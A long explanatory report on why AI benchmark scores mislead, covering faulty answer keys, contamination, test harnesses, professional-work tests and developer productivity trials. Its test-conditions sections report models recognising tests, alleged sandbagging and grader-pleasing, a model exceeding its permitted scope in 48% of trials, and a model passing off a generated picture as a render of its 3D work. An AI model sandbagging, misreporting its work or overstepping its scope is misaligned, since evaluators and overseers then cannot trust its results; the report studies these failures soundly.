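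How much these errors lower the overall score depends on how many errors the other subjects contain. If only the audited questions had errors, a perfect model would lose about four points out of 100. If 30% of the answers were wrong throughout the exam, a perfect model would score about 70%, which is less than Anthropic reports for Claude Fable 5.2. The error rate in the other subjects is therefore probably lower, unless the model often gives the same wrong answers as the answer key. FutureHouse has released a smaller, vetted set of questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the full exam in its index with a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond.

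Epoch AI found an even higher error rate in FrontierMath, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems. In May 2026 it announced in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After people had checked the results, it released a corrected version in June that addressed errors in 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the breakdown:

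- In Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5, out of an original 300.
- In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7, out of an original 50.

If right answers to all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had been marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the original version. The faults therefore do little to explain a score of 5%, but they would have severely distorted the scores of the models that came a year later. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI announced the new version and wrote that it showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities. The old version had evidently understated what the models could do.

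FrontierMath also involves a conflict of interest. OpenAI funded its development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which could help the company prepare its models. This access cannot explain all the high scores, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the rankings when Epoch AI released the corrected version.

### Contamination and faulty graders

In a SWE-bench task, the model receives a description of a fault and the program's code from before programmers fixed it. It must change the code without seeing the tests used to grade its work. Those tests check that the fault is gone and that the rest of the program still works. OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024 because the original had too many unfair tasks. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

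Many unfair tasks survived this review, OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious problems in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single fault, but the original programmers had fixed three at once, and the tests covered all three. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous problems.

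A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best reported score was close to that, at 80.9%, but models had also passed some of the 82, which should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly request. The model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the setting from a later version of the program. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

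OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each task. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the wording of a task's description and the exact fix when given only the task's ID number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had access to the solutions during the questioning, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much.

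This experiment shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not measure how much this raised their scores. Research cited by Margondai and colleagues also indicates memorisation. Given only a description of the problem, models identify the faulty file far more often in the programs that SWE-bench uses than in other programs. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the test, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels it "Flawed".

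OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated the flagged tasks, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, while the engineers judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

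Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that incomplete repairs could pass, the opposite of the fault in the Verified audit. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The top model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Even if it passed all 69 with lax tests, it also passed at least 36 with other faults, through good guesses, luck or memory.

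### Test conditions

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ mostly because the two harnesses let the model keep different information. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, describes both harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the record grows too long, this harness summarises the earlier part, a step called compaction.

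| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness, and it cost less to run. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far better, but the mismatched comparison added 37 points to its lead.

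OpenAI had already shown how much these settings matter in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and adding compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth of the previous amount.

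Critics could object that a company can raise its score by building a harness for one test. When researchers working with Duke University gave Claude Opus 4.6 a hand-made harness, it scored 97.1% on a game they knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, therefore excludes harnesses made for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings available to every customer if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

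The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models, because every model runs under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to deciding whether to release a model, because customers can use those settings too. A regulator who saw only the Standard score of 62.7% would underestimate what the public could do with the model.

The scoring rule for ARC-AGI-3 also makes its percentages easy to misread. The score for each level of a game is the squared ratio of the human's action count to the AI's, with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1% even though it finished the level. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. OpenAI estimates the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A score of 7.8% therefore does not mean the model solved 7.8% of the games, and an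 ordinary player would score roughly 50%.

### Weak construct validity

A test with correct answers, unseen questions and a fair harness can still measure something other than what people think it measures. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) describes a systematic review of this problem. 42 researchers examined 445 benchmarks for language models, including how the benchmarks' makers defined what they were measuring and analysed the results.

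Around half of the benchmarks aimed to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining them. Only 16% of the studies used statistical methods when comparing models, so many of the reported differences could be due to chance. The researchers also give examples of how tests can measure the wrong thing. A logic puzzle with complicated rules for formatting the answer partly tests formatting. A model that solves a school mathematics problem but fails when the numbers change may have memorised a pattern.

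These findings are a reason to examine a benchmark closely, but they do not show that half of all AI test results are wrong. A test of "reasoning" may measure something useful even if its makers never defined the word. The review covers many more benchmarks than the few that companies usually cite, and those few may be better or worse than average. The review describes the faults as fixable and offers a checklist for researchers, developers and regulators.

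Humanity's Last Exam measures less than its name suggests. Mathematics makes up 41% of it, so an overall score reveals much less about a model's knowledge of history, for example, than about its mathematical ability. Its makers acknowledge that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. The University of Sydney's article goes further and argues that an exam written for people measures only exam performance when an AI system takes it. That seems too strong, because a model that can solve new mathematics problems can be useful to someone who needs them solved, however it solves them.

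The "AGI" in ARC-AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Using the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels, but ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which many real problems lack.

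A hard test may also fail to reveal errors on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They arranged the prompts in families of four related questions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. When a model had to succeed consistently across a family and repeated attempts, the average fell to 85.8%. Most errors involved visual perception. A model that can answer graduate-level questions may therefore be unsuitable for a job that requires reading a thousand simple charts without a mistake.

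### Errors that hide ability

Wrong answer keys, overly strict graders and poor test harnesses all cause tests to underestimate models' abilities. Anyone who doubts high scores because tests are unreliable should also doubt low ones, especially if a company cites a low score as evidence that its model is safe.

A limited budget for each attempt can also lead a test to understate a model's ability. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI allows a model one million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. After 660,000 tokens, the model must submit an answer at its next step, and each program it runs must finish within 30 seconds. These limits keep the test affordable, but a user with more money or patience could let the model continue. But a larger budget does not always help. In the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort.

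Time budgets also affect comparisons with people. Margondai and colleagues cite RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when each had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Both results are accurate, but reporting only one would be misleading.

A model can also recognise that it is being tested. In the `edit_only` task, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior", although nobody had shown it the tests. Recognising the test probably helped the model here, but a model could also use that knowledge to do worse on purpose, which is called sandbagging. If the test decides whether a company may release the model, a deliberately low score could lead the company to remove a needed safeguard.

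Evidence that current models sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on dangerous-capability tests is harder to find than evidence of wrong answer keys. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi warns users about sandbagging by GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. He also considers the model very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. These are his own judgements of a new model, and he gives no measured rate for either behaviour.

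Tests of how a model behaves are particularly unreliable if the model can recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI reports testing whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result may reflect better training, but a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would also score zero. To distinguish these explanations, evaluators would need to make the test hard to recognise or compare its results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

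### Whether the upward trend survives the errors

One reply to all these criticisms is that the trend matters more than any single score, since AI systems have mastered one test after another, though different groups built the tests in different ways. Margondai and colleagues defend a version of this view. After discounting gains on contaminated or faulty tests, they conclude that the upward trend remains, as do the results above expert baselines on tests that resist contamination.

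The reply is partly right. Wrong answers in a fixed set of questions limit how high any model can score, so they cannot by themselves explain a rise from 8% to 74%. Contamination could explain some of the rise on public tests, but it is a weaker explanation for gains on FrontierMath, where most problems are private, and on ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games. No single fault explains the gains on all eight tests.

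However, the tests are less independent than they appear. SWE-bench Pro draws on the same kind of material as SWE-bench Verified and shares some of its faults. Companies can also train models on a type of question without seeing the actual test. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, which may have helped the company prepare the model for similar games.

Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games, is a partial check on this explanation. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar games, though he cannot tell from his test what data Anthropic used.

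How questions are selected can also exaggerate the rise. Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that leading models had failed, so those models were bound to score low. A different model with equal knowledge might do better because it knew different things. Test conditions may also have changed, since the newest score allows the model to use tools and the early ones may not. These effects make the speed of improvement less certain than its direction.

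Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a mathematical account of why a fixed test becomes less useful as models improve. In their model, question *j* contributes the following amount to a benchmark's ability to distinguish the best AI systems:

*ω*ⱼ × *φ*(*θ*ⱼ − *c*) × (1 − *z*ⱼ)

Here *ω*ⱼ is the question's weight, *θ*ⱼ is its difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best systems, and *z*ⱼ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the question has leaked or companies have optimised for it. The function *φ* is largest when the difficulty matches the systems' ability. A question contributes little if every leading model can answer it, if none can, or if they have already seen it.

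Suppose all leading models can answer the same 85 questions on a 100-question test. Only the other 15 can distinguish between them, and if the answer key is wrong for 10 of those, only five are useful. A fault that hardly mattered when models scored 10% can therefore dominate the comparison when they score 85%. The SWE-bench Verified audit found so many faulty tasks partly because it examined those that a strong model kept failing.

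Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing useful questions rises ever faster as models improve, because fewer people can write them. They recommend keeping the questions secret while publishing the procedures. Test makers are moving toward secrecy. Artificial Analysis, for example, now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or answers. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find errors. FutureHouse could audit Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public, whereas Epoch AI had to find most of FrontierMath's errors itself.

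The trend also covers a limited kind of work, since most of these tests consist of tasks that a computer can grade and a person can finish within hours. Epoch AI recommends that new tests drop at least one feature of the old design, for example by including images, longer tasks or work that is hard to grade. When its staff gave AI systems the manual for a piece of IKEA furniture and asked in which step each labelled part first appeared, the best models scored around 40%. Rapid progress on short-answer text questions is therefore weak evidence of equal progress on other work.

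### New results in mathematics

Unsolved mathematics problems avoid some of these faults. A model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody has found, and there is no answer key to get wrong. Others can check the proof, however the model found it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is a set of such tests, made up of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer but whose solutions a program can check.

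The best-checked result comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, working in ordinary language within the human time limit. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had scored 28, but experts had to translate the problems into formal language and the systems needed days of computing. The 2025 problems were new, but the people who wrote them already knew the solutions, so the result does not show that a system can do original research.

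Claims about research problems have less outside support. In its post about ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. According to this conjecture, any network that stays connected when any single link is removed has a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. The post names no outside mathematician who has checked the proof. OpenAI also credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve long-standing problems.

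Kelly and colleagues mention "formally verified progress" by OpenAI on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. In formal verification, a program such as Lean checks every step of a proof. This gives strong protection against hidden mistakes in the reasoning, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the claimed result. Progress is also not the same as a complete solution. Kelly and colleagues also mention a reported Lean formalisation of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. "Formalisation" can mean writing a statement in a form that a computer can read, so this description alone does not establish that anyone has proved the hypothesis.

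Mathematicians increasingly report using AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics papers on arXiv that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. ArXiv hosts research that has usually not yet been peer reviewed. In August, 6% of the new papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may come from a greater willingness to admit using AI, and an acknowledgement does not show that the result is correct. A list of problems a model has solved also does not show how often it succeeds, unless the list includes its failures.

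## From test answers to professional work

A model that answers exam questions as well as an expert may still be unable to do the expert's job. A job is a changing collection of tasks, each with a defined result, such as an answer, a letter or a repaired program. The person who holds the job also has to work out which tasks need doing and take responsibility for the results.

A genetic counsellor's job differs from an exam in at least five ways. Families often don't know what they want to find out, so the goal is unclear at the start. A case can last for months. Some of the context, such as which relatives no longer speak to each other, isn't in any file. A wrong risk estimate can lead a couple to an irreversible decision. Finally, the counsellor has to deal with other people, including relatives who disagree and doctors who don't reply. Exams leave out nearly all of this. Researchers have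 built tests that include some of these features, but none of the tests below includes all five.

### GDPval

GDPval is OpenAI's test of professional work, named after gross domestic product. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 high-earning occupations in which people work mostly on computers, all from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote from a spreadsheet of prices and check it against international standards.

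Each task comes with a professional's finished work. Other professionals in the same occupation rank it against the model's work, with neither labeled. A comparison takes over an hour on average. In the original study, which used 220 of the tasks, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI by Brand and Burnham (2026).

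These verdicts are noisy, since two human graders agreed only 71% of the time. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. OpenAI also designed and ran the test, although a competitor's model came first. Margondai and colleagues put more trust in the rapid improvement between model generations than in the score at any one time.

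GDPval barely tests how models handle unclear goals or missing context, because each request contains everything the model needs. To find out how much this helps, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find a figure in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. A professional given the shorter requests would probably do worse too, but could usually ask a colleague.

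The tasks are also fairly short. The researchers put the average at seven hours of professional work, and models did best on tasks under two hours. For the 220 public tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues report a median of 5 hours, while *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, gives 2.34 hours.

### The Remote Labor Index

Models initially did far worse on the Remote Labor Index, a test from the US non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 projects for the test (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025), most of which freelancers on the platform Upwork had already completed for paying clients. The projects include product animations, architectural drawings, musical arrangements and data analysis. The people who did the projects reported a mean time of 29 hours, a median time of 11.5 hours and a median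 price of $200.

The AI system receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the systems' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One typical failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

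Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Nearly all the work was bad, so agreement would have been high even by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the work becomes harder to judge.

The best score rose to about 4% in February 2026 and 15.8% in July. Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Scale Labs, the part of Scale AI that runs the human evaluations, lists Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

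Better test conditions explain some of this rise. In the first evaluations, models had one hour per project and little suitable software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised drafts. Claude Fable 5, then the leader, also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. Customers can buy similar tools and computing time, but the different conditions make comparisons with 2025 less exact.

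The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on earlier models until the judge accepted about as many projects as people had. On GPT-5.5, a model it had not seen, the judge accepted 17.9% of projects, while people accepted 6.3%. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an AI judge can go wrong. Asked for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it, GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not come from it. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice that the picture did not match the model.

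### Why the two tests give different pictures

In February 2026, journalists could have cited one test to report that AI matched professionals on three quarters of tasks, and another to report that it failed at 96% of real work.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects, 10 of them public |
| Origin | written for the test by professionals | mostly past freelance projects |
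| Typical result | text, spreadsheets and slides | designs, 3D models, video and audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Latest score found | 74% (February 2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

The gap has little to do with how the work is judged, since in both tests people decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. Brand and Burnham think project length explains part of the gap, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as projects get longer. Models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

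The kind of work is probably the main reason models do worse on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval. More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and the results are mostly documents, which suit models trained largely on text. The Remote Labor Index favours work that evaluators can look at or listen to in a web browser. Models have been weaker at such work, partly because they struggle to check a drawing or an animation for mistakes. The models also had poorer tools than the freelancers. Photoshop, for example, does not run on the Linux computers the models used.

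Neither test is a fair sample of work done on computers, so a score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. The index excluded back-end programming, the code behind a website or app that users don't see, because evaluators could not easily inspect it in the browser. Models are relatively good at programming, so this may have lowered their scores. The index also excluded tutoring, project management and anything else that requires teamwork or contact with clients, which may have raised the scores.

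Some other tests are closer to the disorder of real office work. In APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, the model has to find the right documents among duplicates and files from unrelated projects. The best score was 30% in February 2026, although the tasks take experts about two hours. TheAgentCompany, an older test that Margondai and colleagues describe, simulates a software company with coworkers the model can consult. The best agents completed roughly 30% of its 175 tasks on their own, but that result predates the current models. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks, the leading model passes 45.9% but has an overall score of 77.4%. The overall score probably gives credit for partly finished work, which would mean that the model gets most of the way through many tasks it doesn't complete.

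In all these tests, someone else has decided what the task is. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even AI systems with near-perfect scores on the tests they reviewed would change jobs rather than eliminate them. Workers would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking.

### Checking the work and paying for mistakes

Checking takes up much of the time that AI saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the average time per task when a professional tries a model once, reviews the result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough:

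*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the review time, *w* is the chance that the result is good enough, and *H* is the time the professional would need without AI. For GPT-5, *M* was about 4.5 minutes, *R* was 109 minutes and *H* was 404 minutes. The researchers used the model's win rate of 39% for *w*. This gives a total of about 360 minutes, so using GPT-5 made the professional only 1.12 times as fast, even though the model itself worked 90 times as fast as the professional.

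If *w* rose to 74%, the share of comparisons that GPT-5.2 Pro later won or tied, the professional would be about 1.8 times as fast. Even a perfect model would make the professional only 3.6 times as fast, because reviewing would still take 109 minutes. The formula somewhat understates the speedup from AI, because it assumes that the professional starts again after a bad result, when correcting it might be quicker, and it leaves out the time companies spend reviewing human work.

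A company could save more by skipping the review, but would then have to accept the model's worst mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate a sample of the work on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional. The experts most often rated it usable but not as good. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and roughly 3% were "catastrophic", a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

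If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, about 1.8% of all its work was catastrophic, or one piece in 55. Using the model without review would save about $360 per task, the cost of the professional's time. The researchers did not measure how often professionals make such mistakes. If professionals never do, catastrophes costing more than about $20,000 on average would cancel the saving, and a wrong diagnosis could easily cost more than that.

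A model's win rate barely reflects its catastrophic mistakes. If GPT-5 had won every comparison in which its work was catastrophic, its win rate would have risen by less than two percentage points. Two models with the same win rate could therefore differ greatly in how safe they are to use without supervision. Models newer than GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, may make fewer such mistakes, but a higher win rate would not show that they do.

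High reliability matters less to someone who wants to misuse a model. An attacker looking for one way into a computer network can discard the failed attempts and use the one that works. A model too unreliable for professional work may therefore still be dangerous.

### Code that passes tests but not review

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, compared automatic grading with the judgement of people who maintain real software. Its study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI has abandoned. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and merging it means accepting it into the official version.

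METR gave four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, 296 changes written by AI to review. The maintainers came from three of the projects in the benchmark and did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR also gave them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

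After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were about 24 percentage points lower than those from the automatic grader. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. Sometimes the only problem was poor style or not following the project's conventions. In other cases, the change did not fix the fault or broke something else.

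The study is better evidence about the automatic tests, which do not check much of what maintainers care about, than about what models can do. It does not show that models cannot write acceptable code, because each model had a single attempt, while a human programmer can usually read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR expects better instructions would solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the rejection rate may be lower now.

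### People working with AI

A model's test score does not measure how much the model helps the person using it. METR studied this in a randomised trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source software developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them faster, and on average they overestimated its effect on their working time by 40 percentage points, according to a later METR report.

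This result is often out of date for current AI tools, which have changed so much since early 2025. METR began a new trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 others, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the original group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one.

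METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to join a trial that required them to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

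A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five take nine hours each and five take two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the five tasks on which AI helps least to the trial, the measured saving will be 10%.

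METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers pickier. Some developers had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026, but its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

Surveys produce much larger numbers. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of the work instead, the medians fell to between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. People can use AI to make, in minutes, an impressive chart they would otherwise never have bothered with, which increases their speed more than the value of their work.

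There are good reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people whom METR emailed responded. METR's own employees, who knew how badly the earlier developers had misjudged their speed, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable by two or more measures. It could see the public results of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

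Research in other fields also suggests that adding a person to a good AI system does not always improve the result. Margondai and colleagues conclude from experiments that teams of a person and an AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone, mainly because people accept the AI's answer without checking it. Most experiments in the largest review predate today's language models and used simpler systems, so the size of the effect may be different now.

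Comparing AI with people who must work alone can also be unfair to the people. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use a search engine or consult colleagues. In a hospital they could do both, and would probably refer many of these patients to a specialist. The context and contact that tests remove can therefore help professionals as well as burden them.

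### Research ability

Research is a hard test of professional ability because nobody knows the answer in advance. *TasteVal*, the October 2026 test that uses the best human attempt as its expert baseline, covers one part of research through eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets their results, while a separate AI system writes the code, so the score depends less on programming skill. Human experts do the tasks under the same conditions, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments.

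The main score, called the compute multiplier, measures how efficiently the model uses computing time. Each attempt has a budget of 40 hours on one AI chip. If the expert needs all 40 hours to reach a result and the model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It therefore did better than the expert baseline, though with only eight tasks it is unclear by how much. An attempt cost about $280 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,100 for a human expert.

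The tasks are tidier than most research because the model receives a score after each experiment and can always tell whether it is making progress. The test's makers removed this score from four of the tasks and hid how they would calculate the final score. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The experts who set the baseline had also seen their scores, so the models might compare better against experts working under the same harder conditions.

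The models' research was also not very original. An AI system classified 540 of their final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. Most adjusted or combined known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either. About 72% of their submissions combined existing methods, 20% adjusted one, and 8% changed part of a method. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little to develop a new idea, or these tasks may not need one.

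The best experts were more careful about chance than Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment. They began by measuring how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Skipping this step might do little harm in a test that automatically scores the final result, but a scientist who published every lucky run as a discovery would soon mislead other people.

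TasteVal also doesn't test how well a model chooses research problems, since its makers supply all eight. A model could therefore do better than TasteVal's experts and still be a poor choice to lead a laboratory, where someone has to decide which questions are worth years of work and persuade others to fund them.

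## How fast capabilities are rising

The speed of progress determines how long a test result stays useful. A law about today's models that takes two years to write will apply to much newer ones. The speed is hard to measure because models score near the maximum on most benchmarks within a few years, and scores on an old test are not directly comparable with scores on its replacement. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring the length of tasks that models can complete, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids it by combining many benchmarks into a single scale.

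### METR's time horizon, step by step

METR wanted to compare models as different as GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. No benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude, so METR combined three sets of tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. One set contains 66 short steps that each take software developers 1 to 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, contains research problems that are hard, but most experts can make progress on them in eight hours.

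Skilled people do the tasks first, and METR uses the time they need as the measure of difficulty. It then runs the model on the same tasks and records which attempts succeed. Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to the results:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* determines how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *P* is one half. The logarithms make every doubling of task length count equally, so going from one minute to two is the same step as going from four hours to eight.

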